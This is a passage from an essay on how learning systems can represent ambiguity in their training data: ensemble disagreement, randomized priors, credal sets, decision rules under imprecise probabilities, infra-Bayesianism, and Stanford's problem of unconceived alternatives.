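Learning g exactly doesn't remove this error. Suppose a learner predicts g + e for some mixture, and let h = x_A x_B. The squared error is (e − λh)² if the coefficient is λ and (e + λh)² if it is −λ. These average to e² + λ²h², which is at least λ²h². The training data are the same in both cases, so e can't depend on which coefficient is true. For any method, the expected squared error in the worse case is therefore at least λ² times the average of h² over the new mixtures. Predicting g alone achieves this minimum, and more data without joint measurements can't lower it.

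Separately trained models can agree even when their training data leave the answer ambiguous. If every member of an ensemble extends g to the new mixtures in the same way and leaves out the interaction, their predictions agree perfectly. Yet if λ could lie anywhere between −Λ and Λ, the predictions of hypotheses that fit the data can differ by as much as 2Λh, which is 1.2 for the mixture above when Λ = 10.

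This proves that disagreement can be zero when ambiguity is large, but the proof assumes that the members share the omission. Sevi and Laulainen also ran a simulation in which they increased Λ from 0.25 to 3 without changing the training data. The squared width of the ambiguity grew 144-fold. The disagreement stayed exactly the same, even among neural networks and other models that could represent interactions, because their training had not changed. An ensemble that included the two extreme hypotheses matched the ambiguity exactly, but only because the researchers had added the missing interaction by hand.

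### Tests on real materials

For a test on real data, Sevi and Laulainen used measurements of catalysts from four sets of six elements, with about 2,200 mixtures in each set. For each pair of elements within a set (60 pairs in all), they hid every mixture that contained both, trained models on the rest and tested them on the hidden mixtures. Some pairs were consistently harder than others, and the order of difficulty was nearly the same for three kinds of model, with an agreement of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

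The test did not show that disagreement among models predicts which pairs are hard. Across an ensemble of seven models, disagreement had a correlation of 0.62 with difficulty, but three of the models were of the same kinds used to measure difficulty, so an erratic model could have raised both numbers. With only the other four models, the correlation fell to 0.043. The 90 percent interval ran from −0.42 to 0.49, so the true correlation may not be near zero. A rule fitted to three of the sets also predicted difficulty in the fourth worse than guessing the fourth set's average.

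The figure of 0.62 has some value, since people who use an ensemble want to know where it goes wrong. But a warning that depends on which models are in the ensemble is poor evidence about which hypotheses the data cannot distinguish.

A few joint measurements predicted the order of difficulty better than disagreement alone. With 20 randomly chosen measurements for each pair, about 3 percent of the hidden mixtures, predictions for a new set had a correlation of up to 0.54, compared with −0.03 for disagreement without joint measurements. Most of the improvement came from how widely the 20 results varied, which can be calculated without modeling the interaction. The measurements still gave almost no indication of how large the errors would be.

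Joint measurements also improved the predictions. If the interaction is a polynomial of degree three or less, the data for a mixture of six elements leave exactly six coefficients undetermined for each pair. Sevi and Laulainen used 15 joint measurements to estimate them. The typical squared error was 25 percent lower than when they used the same number of measurements to fit six generic features, and it was lower for 98 percent of pairs. Choosing the measurements carefully instead of at random gave a smaller reduction, about 11 percent. Targeting the mixtures where the fitted interaction was most uncertain worked almost exactly as well as minimizing the average uncertainty.

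In a second experiment, they removed joint measurements from a model that already had them. They used 7,467 structures from the Materials Project, a database of computed properties, and a network already trained to represent materials. For 90 percent of the 30 pairs they tested, removing the joint data made the model worse at ranking materials by stability, while removing equally many other examples had little effect. The typical loss was small. The correlation between predicted and true rankings fell by 0.023 for a simple linear predictor and about 0.1 for one based on decision trees. Among the pairs with the largest losses, restoring 32 joint examples recovered about a quarter of the loss. The theoretical bound describes the worst case, and for many real pairs the missing interaction has a limited effect on the rankings.

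### When disagreement is informative

Ensembles became popular because they often work. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles matched or beat approximate Bayesian neural networks on standard tests of uncertainty and were less confident about kinds of input missing from the training data. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained also differed far more on distorted photographs than on ordinary ones.

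*Wrong Together* (2026) tested ensembles of language models that simulate how people in different countries would answer questions. For estimates of differences, the models disagreed more on a randomly chosen wrong estimate than on a randomly chosen right one about 87 percent of the time. For estimates of absolute levels, the figure was 16 points lower, probably because a bias common to all the models can cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from another but remains in the levels. Using one model from each family had little effect. Real answers from seven countries made it possible to estimate the shared bias for each question, and subtracting that bias lowered the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129.

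Disagreement is also a more reliable sign of error near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five networks that predict what a robot's camera will show next. Their disagreement correlated with their error at 0.678 when the robot acted much as it had in training. When the robot acted at random, the correlation was 0.027, which is too close to zero to be evidence of a relationship.

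Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a more worrying pattern in a simulation of a robot pushing a block. For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56. On a slippery floor, error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor.

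The networks received the position and velocity of the robot's pusher as numbers but did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, so they could not detect that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak expect that training a more varied ensemble of the same design would not fix this. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal the change, since the error roughly doubled, but this comparison is possible only after the robot has acted.

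Disagreement can also raise false alarms. A change in lighting raised the robot ensemble's disagreement more than any change in friction did, although lighting had no effect on how the block moved. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), on programs that outline part of the brain in medical scans, notes that a change in image quality can raise disagreement. High disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the cause is a poor image or a question the training data left open.

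### Giving each member its own prior

Engineers can design an ensemble so that its members differ where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) adds a second network to each member, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network's output and that of an ordinary trainable network. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits a slightly altered copy of the data. Where there are plenty of data, the trainable networks cancel the differences between the fixed ones and the members agree, but the differences can remain elsewhere.

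Adding the fixed networks matters most when the data vary little. If an agent has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. With the fixed networks, their predictions for those places are likely to differ, which gives the agent a reason to explore them.

For linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband and colleagues prove that the method produces exact samples from the posterior. It requires the engineer to draw the fixed weights from the prior, add the right amount of noise to the training answers and penalise large changes by the right amount. In the two-feature example, the members' values of w₂ then have the spread τ that the prior specifies. This removes the error that Young found, because the engineer has chosen the spread to represent a belief instead of getting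 it from a training setting.

There is no such proof for ordinary neural networks, although the method did better in practice than ensembles without priors. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that randomised priors were crucial for improving on plain ensembles when models had to predict several answers together. But the researchers drew those priors from the same process that generated the data, which engineers can rarely do with a real problem.

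Randomised priors also share a weakness with all other priors, in that somebody has to choose them. A random function of the pixels on a CoinRun screen has no particular connection to coins or to the ends of levels. An ensemble with such priors might disagree about a level with a moved coin because the screen looks unfamiliar, and the amount of disagreement would not correspond to a reasonable credence in "coin". The priors also would not prevent the collapse in models trained across many tasks, because those models are trained on the answers at X = 1, where a flexible enough trainable part would learn to cancel the fixed part. Other methods train the ensemble members to disagree with one another, which amounts to searching for rivals.

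### What high and low disagreement show

Suppose several models fit the training data and the held-out data equally well but give different answers for a new input. Their disagreement is enough to show that the data leave the answer open, because the models are themselves examples of rival hypotheses. It doesn't show that the rivals are serious, since the models may differ only in parts of their starting weights that training left unchanged. Nor is the share of models that favour an answer a credence in it. But a user has good reason not to rely on any one model for that input without further evidence.

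Low disagreement shows much less, only that this training procedure tends to produce the same answer when run repeatedly on these data. How strongly this supports the claim that the data settle the answer depends on how often the models would agree even if the data didn't settle it. Suppose they agree 95 percent of the time when the data settle the answer and 90 percent of the time when they don't. Agreement then raises one's credence that the data settle the answer from 0.5 to only about 0.51. If the models agreed just 10 percent of the time when the data didn't settle the answer, agreement would raise that credence to about 0.90.

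Engineers can estimate that second rate by creating ties on purpose. They can remove the examples that distinguish two known rules, as Sevi and Laulainen did with pairs of elements, then retrain the ensemble and measure how often its members still agree on the removed cases. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, likewise says that only experiments can establish whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. For Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles, the rate would probably be close to 100 percent, so agreement would be almost no evidence that the data had distinguished the rules. The estimate applies only to ties similar to those the engineers created.

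## Do sets of probabilities express the ambiguity better than a single probability?

When the data cannot distinguish between hypotheses, the probabilities a Bayesian learner gives them depend on a prior that someone chose, and those an ensemble gives may depend on the size of its starting weights. The evidence often supports neither set of numbers. Some philosophers and engineers therefore prefer a learner that keeps many probability distributions and reports the range of probabilities they give.

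### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any distribution in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The committee holds only the opinions that all its members share. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' theorem.

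The hidden bit J has no effect on labels at X = 0, but every label at X = 1 equals J. Suppose the probabilities that the set's members assign to J = 1 range from 0.2 to 0.8. At X = 0, every member assigns a probability of 0.5 to a label of 1. At X = 1, the probabilities for that label range from 0.2 to 0.8, because the label equals J. Labels from X = 0 don't change the probability any member assigns to J = 1, so this range is the same after a million of them. One label from X = 1 reveals J, and then all the members assign the same probability to J = 1.

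A precise Bayesian can also tell the two cases apart by measuring the epistemic part of its uncertainty, but the set avoids relying on one arbitrary prior. At X = 1, a learner with a credence of 0.5 that J is 1 reports an epistemic part of 0.69, while one with a credence of 0.2 reports 0.50, and the data don't favour either credence. The set includes both, though somebody also had to choose its limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

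The interval leaves out some of the information in the set. Every distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to any two labels at X = 1 matching, but a user cannot tell this from seeing "0.2 to 0.8" for each label.

### Joyce's argument

The philosopher James Joyce argues that credences should be no more precise than the evidence. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, by Vallinder, illustrates the argument with three urns of 100 marbles. The first contains 50 black marbles and 50 white ones. The second contains only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. We are told nothing about the colours in the third. For the first urn, the credence that a randomly drawn marble will be black should be 0.5. For the third, the principle of indifference gives different answers for different lists of colours, as it did for different lists of CoinRun hypotheses. Joyce thinks that finding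 the right list would not solve the problem, because the evidence about the second and third urns is too limited to justify any precise credence.

Credal sets also avoid the puzzle about water and wine. The set of all distributions over the ratio of water to wine is also the set of all distributions over the ratio of wine to water, so it doesn't matter which ratio we use.

Defenders of precise credences reply that such credences can already represent how much evidence supports them. After a hundred tosses of a coin, half of them heads, one more toss hardly changes the credence in heads, but the first toss of an untested coin may change it a lot. This reply is good for the purpose of reporting, since a system could state how much its credence would change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the reply doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar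 coin when the credence is 0.5 for both.

The width of a probability interval doesn't reliably measure how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also make the interval wide. If one trustworthy witness says that a coin favours heads and another says that it favours tails, the interval may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

### Evidence that widens the interval

Roger White objects that evidence can make a precise credence imprecise, an effect known as dilation. In his example, as Mahtani describes it in *Imprecise Probabilities*, you know nothing about some claim P, so your credences in it run from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. They write whichever is true, "P" or "not P", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then toss the coin. It lands with "P" facing up.

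Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. You now know the coin landed heads if and only if P is true, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in P. If each member of your credal set updates by Bayes' theorem, your credences in heads will range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not P" had landed facing up. White finds this hard to accept, because seeing a claim you know nothing about doesn't seem to be evidence about how a fair coin landed.

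Dilation looks more reasonable in the earlier example about tablets. Adults are equally likely to need one tablet or two, and children need either the same dose or the other one. Suppose credences in "same" run from 0.2 to 0.8. Before any trials, every member of the set gives a probability of 0.5 that a child needs two tablets, because the adult dose is equally likely to be either. Trials then show that adults need two. A child now needs two only if "same" is true, so the interval becomes 0.2 to 0.8, as it would have if adults had needed one. The original 0.5 was precise only because ignorance about adults hid the effect of ignorance about children. Once the trials have settled the adult dose, a doctor should want to hear about the remaining ignorance about children.

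White also argues that if you know you will have a wide interval whatever you learn, you should have it already. But no single member of the set breaks this rule. A member with a credence of 0.8 in "same" will end up at 0.8 if adults need two tablets and 0.2 if they need one, and the average is 0.5, its current credence. The two possible later intervals have the same endpoints, but the member at the top of one is at the bottom of the other.

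Dilation has a more serious consequence for decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a precise Bayesian expect to do worse. Suppose a bet wins £10 if a child needs two tablets and loses £8 otherwise. Before the trials, every probability in the learner's set gives the bet an expected gain of £1. Afterwards, the most pessimistic gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8, an expected loss of £4.40. A learner that judges bets by the lowest expected value in its set would accept the bet before the trials and refuse it afterwards, whatever they showed. If it foresaw this, it would prefer not to see the results. This is a fault in the learner's decision rule rather than in its reports, but it is a good reason not to adopt that rule without modification.

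### Sets that never learn

A set can also be so wide that relevant evidence doesn't change it, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose credences in "coin" run from 0.2 to 0.8, and a reward at a moved coin multiplies the odds by 19, as in the earlier example. The interval becomes 0.83 to 0.99. But if the set contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1, the interval stays the same, even after rewards at a hundred moved coins. Each credence in "coin" rises, but for any number between 0 and 1, some lower credence rises to exactly that number.

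Vallinder argues that inertia is a general problem for Joyce's view. If the set must include every distribution compatible with the evidence, a learner with little evidence has to start with almost all of them, and inertia will affect almost all its beliefs. The learner can avoid this by leaving out some distributions that the evidence allows, but that choice is largely subjective, so the view loses much of its advantage over choosing a single prior.

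Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is not an issue for a large class of credal sets. A formula from the paper shows how a set can start wide and still learn. After h heads in n tosses of a coin with unknown bias, certain priors give heads on the next toss a probability of

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Here γ is the starting credence in heads, and a larger λ makes learning slower. With λ = 2, the credence after 24 heads in a row is about 24/26, or 0.92, when γ is close to 0, and nearly 1 when γ is close to 1. A set with every starting credence between 0 and 1 can therefore learn quickly if λ is fixed. But with γ = 0.01 and λ = 10,000, the credence after 24 heads is only 0.012, so a set that includes members with arbitrarily large λ has the inertia problem again.

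This largely solves the practical problem, because an engineer can limit λ, but it doesn't answer Vallinder's objection, because the limit is a decision about how fast to learn and doesn't come from the evidence. A user should therefore ask why an interval stays wide. In the hidden-bit example, it stays wide because the training labels contain no evidence about J. In the example with a hundred moved coins, there is evidence, but the interval stays wide because of the choice of set.

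### Two rules for acting on an interval

Mahtani compares two decision rules using a bet that costs £5 and pays back £10 if it rains tomorrow. An agent's credences in rain range from 0.4 to 0.8. The expected value of the bet is −£1 at a credence of 0.4, since −5 + 0.4 × 10 = −1, and £3 at a credence of 0.8. A permissive rule allows any action that has the highest expected value on at least one credence in the set, so the agent may either take the bet or refuse it. The maximin rule compares actions by their lowest expected value, which is −£1 for taking the bet and £0 for refusing, so the agent must refuse.

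Maximin can explain choices that precise credences can't. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Someone with precise credences who wants the best chance of winning can't have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. But the lowest possible probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so maximin recommends both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments found this pattern less common than researchers had thought.

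In CoinRun, maximin can favor choosing at random. Suppose an agent has time to reach only the coin or the end of the level, and the correct target is worth one point. If its credences that the coin is correct run from 0.2 to 0.8, each target has a lowest expected reward of 0.2 points. Choosing between them with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.5 points under every credence in the set. An agent with a single precise credence would never expect to gain by choosing at random.

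A user can sometimes act on the interval without settling which prior or decision rule is right. In the earlier example, the user can pay £2 to see another label before betting £10 on the next one. At X = 1, paying guarantees a gain of £8. Guessing at once has a higher expected gain only if the user is more than 90 percent sure of the label. No probability in the set is that high for any label, so the user should pay under both rules.

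### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that rational agents must have precise credences because no decision rule for imprecise ones is acceptable. Bet A loses $10 if some claim H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who cares only about money knows that it will be offered A and then immediately B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. An agent with a precise credence won't refuse both, because A is attractive if its credence in H is below 0.6 and B is attractive if it is above 0.4.

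Now suppose the agent's credences in H run from 0.1 to 0.8. The permissive rule lets it refuse each bet. Maximin, applied to one bet at a time, requires it to refuse both, since the lowest expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B.

Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. It would then put a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, but it is hard to see how evidence too vague to justify a precise credence could justify a precise price. The agent could instead plan to accept B whenever it has refused A. Elga objects that the possible gains and losses from B are the same whether or not the agent was offered A first, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

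According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler (in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) and others replied to Elga that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has conceded this. Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), counts choices over time as evidence for imprecise credences, because our intuitions about such choices are more complicated than Elga allows.

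Elga's argument is a stronger objection to using a credal set to make choices one at a time than to reporting the set. If an agent compares whole plans in advance, taking both bets is better by $5 than refusing both under every probability in its set. Designers can build a program that makes such a plan and keeps to it. It is still disputed whether keeping to the plan is rational when bet B arrives, but a user who only wants to know what the evidence leaves open doesn't need to settle that.

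### How machine learning builds the sets

The simplest way to get an interval is to use an ensemble of networks. If three networks estimate an event's probability as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, an engineer can report "0.1 to 0.9" instead of the average. But if every network has learned the same rule, the interval shrinks to a point.

Another method keeps every model whose likelihood is at least some fraction of the best model's, say a tenth. After five heads in ten tosses, this keeps every coin bias from about 0.20 to 0.80. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it keeps only those from about 0.47 to 0.53. In the hidden-bit example, the training labels are equally likely under both values of J, so both pass any threshold. The probability of a 1 at X = 1 then runs from 0 to 1, however many labels come from X = 0. The method handles this tie correctly without a prior. But the interval after ten tosses is almost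 the same as the hidden-bit interval of 0.2 to 0.8, and more data of the same kind would narrow only the coin interval. An interval therefore needs a note about which data would narrow it.

Finding all the models that pass the threshold can be difficult. Parikh describes a similar set of all models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best. A program can list every model in this set if the models are small decision trees. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, more than 1,000 trees came within 1 percent of the best performance. Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large dataset, so engineers can use only those their search finds. "Reach the coin" would have passed any threshold in the original CoinRun experiment, but a search that only repeated the usual training would probably have missed it.

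A network can also learn to output sets directly. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) developed a "random-set" network that can assign belief to a group of classes without dividing it among them. For example, it might assign 0.5 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat or dog". The probability of a cat is then between 0.5 and 0.8. Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only some of them, such as 20 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

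In one test, Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3 from −90 to 90 degrees. The network's uncertainty was low for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and high beyond that. In another, the intervals were narrow for photographs from CIFAR-10 and varied in width for two unfamiliar collections. The network therefore responded to unfamiliar pictures, which is useful but different from recognising a tie. A test for ties could use Shah and colleagues' pictures, which paired a digit with a vehicle. If a random-set network had learned to use both, it could assign belief to the two classes together when the digit indicated one class and the vehicle the other. If it had learned only the digit, the conflict would not affect its output.

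Choosing what to reward in training is also harder for sets. With a precise probability, a loss of −log p gives a learner the best expected score only if it reports its actual credence. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities. An engineer still has to decide how much to penalise a wide interval. Manchingal's measure for comparing methods combines a prediction's distance from the right answer with its imprecision, and which method does best may depend on how the trade-off between them is set.

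### Ranges that come with their assumptions

Econometricians have long reported ranges without assigning credences to the values inside them. In partial identification, an approach developed by Charles Manski and others, the researcher states assumptions and reports every value compatible with them and the data. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have a job. Of the 800 who answer, 480 say yes. If none of the other 200 has a job, 48 percent of the 1,000 have one, and if all of them do, 68 percent have one. A survey of 10,000 people with the same proportions of yes, no and missing answers would give the same range.

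An assumption can narrow the range. If people who don't answer are no more likely to have a job than people who do, at most 60 percent of the 200 have one, and the range becomes 48 to 60 percent. A reader who doubts the assumption can go back to the wider range.

Parikh treats partial identification as the special case in which the tolerance ε is zero and several models remain tied no matter how large the sample is. Sevi and Laulainen's work on materials also has this form, because the range of possible predictions depends on an assumed limit on the interaction between two elements. Someone who assumes a limit twice as high gets a range twice as wide.

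For reporting a tie, stating what the data leave open seems better than giving a credal set with unexplained endpoints. The endpoints of "0.2 to 0.8" depend on somebody's unstated opinion about J. The statement "Every label at X = 1 is the same, and the training data do not show whether it is 0 or 1" depends on no such opinion, and the user can see from it what to check. However, a range doesn't show which values are more likely. If there is good evidence for favouring one hypothesis, such as a record of what similar games reward, a report should include that as well.

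### Partial descriptions of the environment

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses, but the real world is usually too complicated for any learner to describe in full. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, aims to provide guarantees even when the learner's hypotheses include no complete, true description of the environment. Each hypothesis is a credal set, so it can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might include the rule that touching the coin earns a point, but not how the obstacles move or whether they react to the agent.

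The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. If the true environment fits one of the partial descriptions, and the family of descriptions is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as any policy could guarantee given only that description. The theory also changes how the agent updates. In the bet on tablets, an ordinary maximin agent gives up a good plan after seeing the trial results. An infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the plan because it also tracks what the plan would have earned under the results that did not occur.

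In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the right description. Their results cover environments where the distribution can change within the set every round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which families of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than time raised to some power less than one. The bounds improved on earlier ones for two standard kinds of problem. Appel and Kosoy did not address how to run such an agent efficiently, so their work is far from a method for training large networks.

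The guarantee still requires at least one of the partial descriptions to be true. If all of them include "reaching the end earns the reward", an environment that rewards only the coin fits none of them, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If some instead include "getting the coin earns the reward", the original CoinRun levels still can't distinguish them from the others.

### Narrow and wrong

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about quantities inside a frame from uncertainty about whether the frame's variables, categories and class of models are adequate. A credal set can express the second kind only if whoever constructs it allows for it, for example by giving a range of credences to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true.

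If a learner's set of hypotheses leaves out the true one, the interval of its predictions may be narrow and still exclude the truth. Suppose every hypothesis in the set omits the interaction between elements A and B, and together they predict a value between 1.9 and 2.1 for a mixture that contains both. If the value would be 2.0 without the interaction, and the interaction adds 0.6, the true value is 2.6. Measuring more mixtures that lack one of the two elements would only narrow the interval around 2.0.

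## What can a system say about hypotheses it has never represented?

If every hypothesis in a credal set leaves out the interaction between two elements, no calculation over the set will reveal the omission. The same is true of a single posterior or an ensemble. Any reason to suspect that a hypothesis is missing has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of how often similar lists of hypotheses have turned out to be incomplete. Philosophers have argued at length about one such record, the history of science.

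### Darwin's missing alternative

Scientists often reach a theory by listing the possible explanations, finding evidence against all but one, and accepting the one that is left. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth must be guilty. This reasoning is sound if the list of suspects is complete, but if a sixth person was hiding in the cellar, the fifth suspect could be innocent even though the other four were rightly cleared.

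John Stuart Mill wrote that besides the hypotheses we know, there are probably a thousand equally possible ones that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kyle Stanford developed this idea into an argument based on the history of science, in works such as *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006).

According to the argument, accepting a theory by eliminating its rivals is reliable only if we can be reasonably sure that we have considered every serious alternative. In fields far from everyday observation, such as the study of what matter is made of, past scientists repeatedly accepted a theory without having thought of a serious rival that fitted their evidence at least as well. Present scientists are probably in the same position. We should therefore not believe their theories in those fields insofar as the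 theories rest on elimination, though we can still use them to make predictions.

One of Stanford's main cases is pangenesis, Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and help to form the same part in the offspring. A mother's nose would then be one of the causes of her child's nose. Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Darwin did not consider that the two noses might have a common cause, hereditary material that shaped the mother's nose and that she passed on to her child. Both accounts fit the resemblance between parents and children, but they differ about what would happen if something altered the mother's nose, since on the second account the change would not affect the child.

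August Weismann, a later biologist, did not think of a process by which specialised cells could each contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Stanford argues that these missing alternatives were serious, because later biologists accepted them.

### What the history of biology can show

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford's evidence is mainly about individuals. His three main examples, Darwin, Francis Galton and Weismann, come from a period of about 25 years when few people worked on heredity. Other scientists soon thought of what these three had missed. A larger community with more time might think of everything that matters, even if each member is unimaginative. Stanford replied that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no clear boundary, so no finite search could give us much confidence that we had covered it.

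Ruhmkorff argues that the historical cases do not support this reply. They show that scientists often fail to notice alternatives that exist, but not that any alternatives remain, just as people who are bad at noticing tigers can't conclude that there is always a tiger nearby. Also, Stanford's examples are successive theories about the same phenomenon, so at most one could have been right, and the sequence was bound to look like a series of failures. If each field has only a few plausible theories, such failures are encouraging, because a field with five plausible theories that has rejected four is probably closer to the truth than one that has rejected none.

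This objection seems right to me, but it doesn't show that today's lists are complete. Ruhmkorff acknowledges that defenders of current theories have yet to give evidence that few serious alternatives remain. The matter is also hard to settle from the historical record, which contains many cases in which scientists had missed something but no agreed cases in which they had thought of everything. To identify such a case, we would have to know that a current theory has no serious rivals.

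Biologists may also have been more careful than the argument assumes. *Presume It Not* re-examines the nineteenth-century work on heredity and argues that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory just because it is the best explanation available. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". If the paper is right, he is a better model for how to report a theory than for how to infer one, since he warned that his might not last.

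Chakravartty (2007) raised a different objection in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, calling Stanford's argument a red herring. Philosophers already had to answer the "pessimistic induction", the argument that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. A common reply is that the parts of those theories responsible for their success were true and survive in today's theories. If that reply works, it also answers Stanford's argument.

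Magnus replies that other answers to the pessimistic induction don't carry over to the problem of theories nobody has thought of. For example, Peter Lipton compared the development of theories to natural selection. On this view, the failure of many past theories is a reason to trust the survivors. But scientists can only choose among theories that somebody has thought of, just as natural selection can only act on organisms that have arisen, and better testing doesn't add new theories to choose from.

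Magnus also questions what makes a missing alternative serious. In 1785, physicists had observed only objects that moved slowly enough for Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity to give practically the same results. Stanford would count relativity as a serious alternative at that date because physicists later accepted it. Magnus thinks physicists could reasonably have dismissed it by the standards of 1785. If later acceptance were enough to make an alternative serious, he argues, the idea that we live in a computer simulation would also be serious today, merely because some future experience might convince us of it.

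Magnus is probably right about what a physicist in 1785 should have believed. But a physicist who reasonably ignored relativity would still have been wrong about a particle moving at half the speed of light. Someone relying on the prediction would have been safer with a note that nobody had tested the theory at such speeds, and the physicist could have written that note without having heard of relativity.

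Magnus concludes that Stanford's argument works only case by case, where a theory rests on eliminating alternatives and we have no good reason to think the list of alternatives is complete. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* gives another reason to avoid sweeping conclusions. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own positions, so the history of philosophy supports a parallel induction. If both inductions are good, we should not believe Stanford's general conclusion, because it is itself a philosophical position. A record of omissions in one well-defined field avoids this difficulty.

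### From scientists to trained models

Lipton's comparison with natural selection applies quite directly to machine learning. Training moves a network away from settings that fit the data badly, but it can keep only settings that it reaches. The CoinRun agents passed every test in their training levels, even though training never produced the goal "reach the coin".

We can't use the historical record to estimate how often trained models miss hypotheses. Darwin could have understood the idea of a gene if someone had explained it to him, whereas an agent whose pictures leave out the coin can't learn the coin rule. But a large language model has learned from descriptions of far more hypotheses than any Victorian biologist knew. A hypothesis that a model lacks may also be obvious to its developers, as the coin rule was to the researchers who moved the coins.

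A useful record would have to come from models. It could be better than the historical record in one respect, because engineers who build a task know its true rule and can identify the cases in which nothing important was missing. Suppose they give a system 200 tasks and record every rule it gives any credence. If the true rule is absent in 30 tasks, its miss rate is 15 percent.

They should count only tasks where some rule on the system's list fits the training data well, because a bad fit would already be a warning. They must also decide in advance what counts as missing a rule. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that no simple definition of a "relevant" missed theory makes Stanford's induction as strong as it first seems, and the same problem arises here. Suppose the true rule is "touch the end wall" and the system's list includes only "move to the far right". Whether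 this counts as a miss should depend on whether the system will meet walls it can pass through.

A record with no misses would need careful interpretation too. A system with a true miss rate of 6 percent would still complete 50 tasks without a miss about 4.5 percent of the time (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). And engineers can build tasks only around rules they have thought of, so the record would leave out the cases most like Darwin's, in which nobody has the right idea. Problems whose answers emerged only after the system's training would test those cases better, but there are fewer of them.

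Magnus doubts that such cases would yield a general rate even for science, because the obstacles to a complete list vary so much from one field to another. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* considers whether John Ioannidis's approach to medical research might help. He attributed the high failure rate of published medical findings to features of the research, such as small samples and trials without randomisation. Developers could similarly check whether a model misses more rules when its data come from a single source or its sensors leave out part of the scene. If so, they would have reason for extra doubt about a new task with those features, even in an unfamiliar field.

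### A hypothesis with no likelihood

In the usual Bayesian calculation, the credences in the listed hypotheses add up to 1. That leaves 0 for everything else, and updating by Bayes' theorem can't raise a credence of 0. The learner is in effect certain that the truth is on its list.

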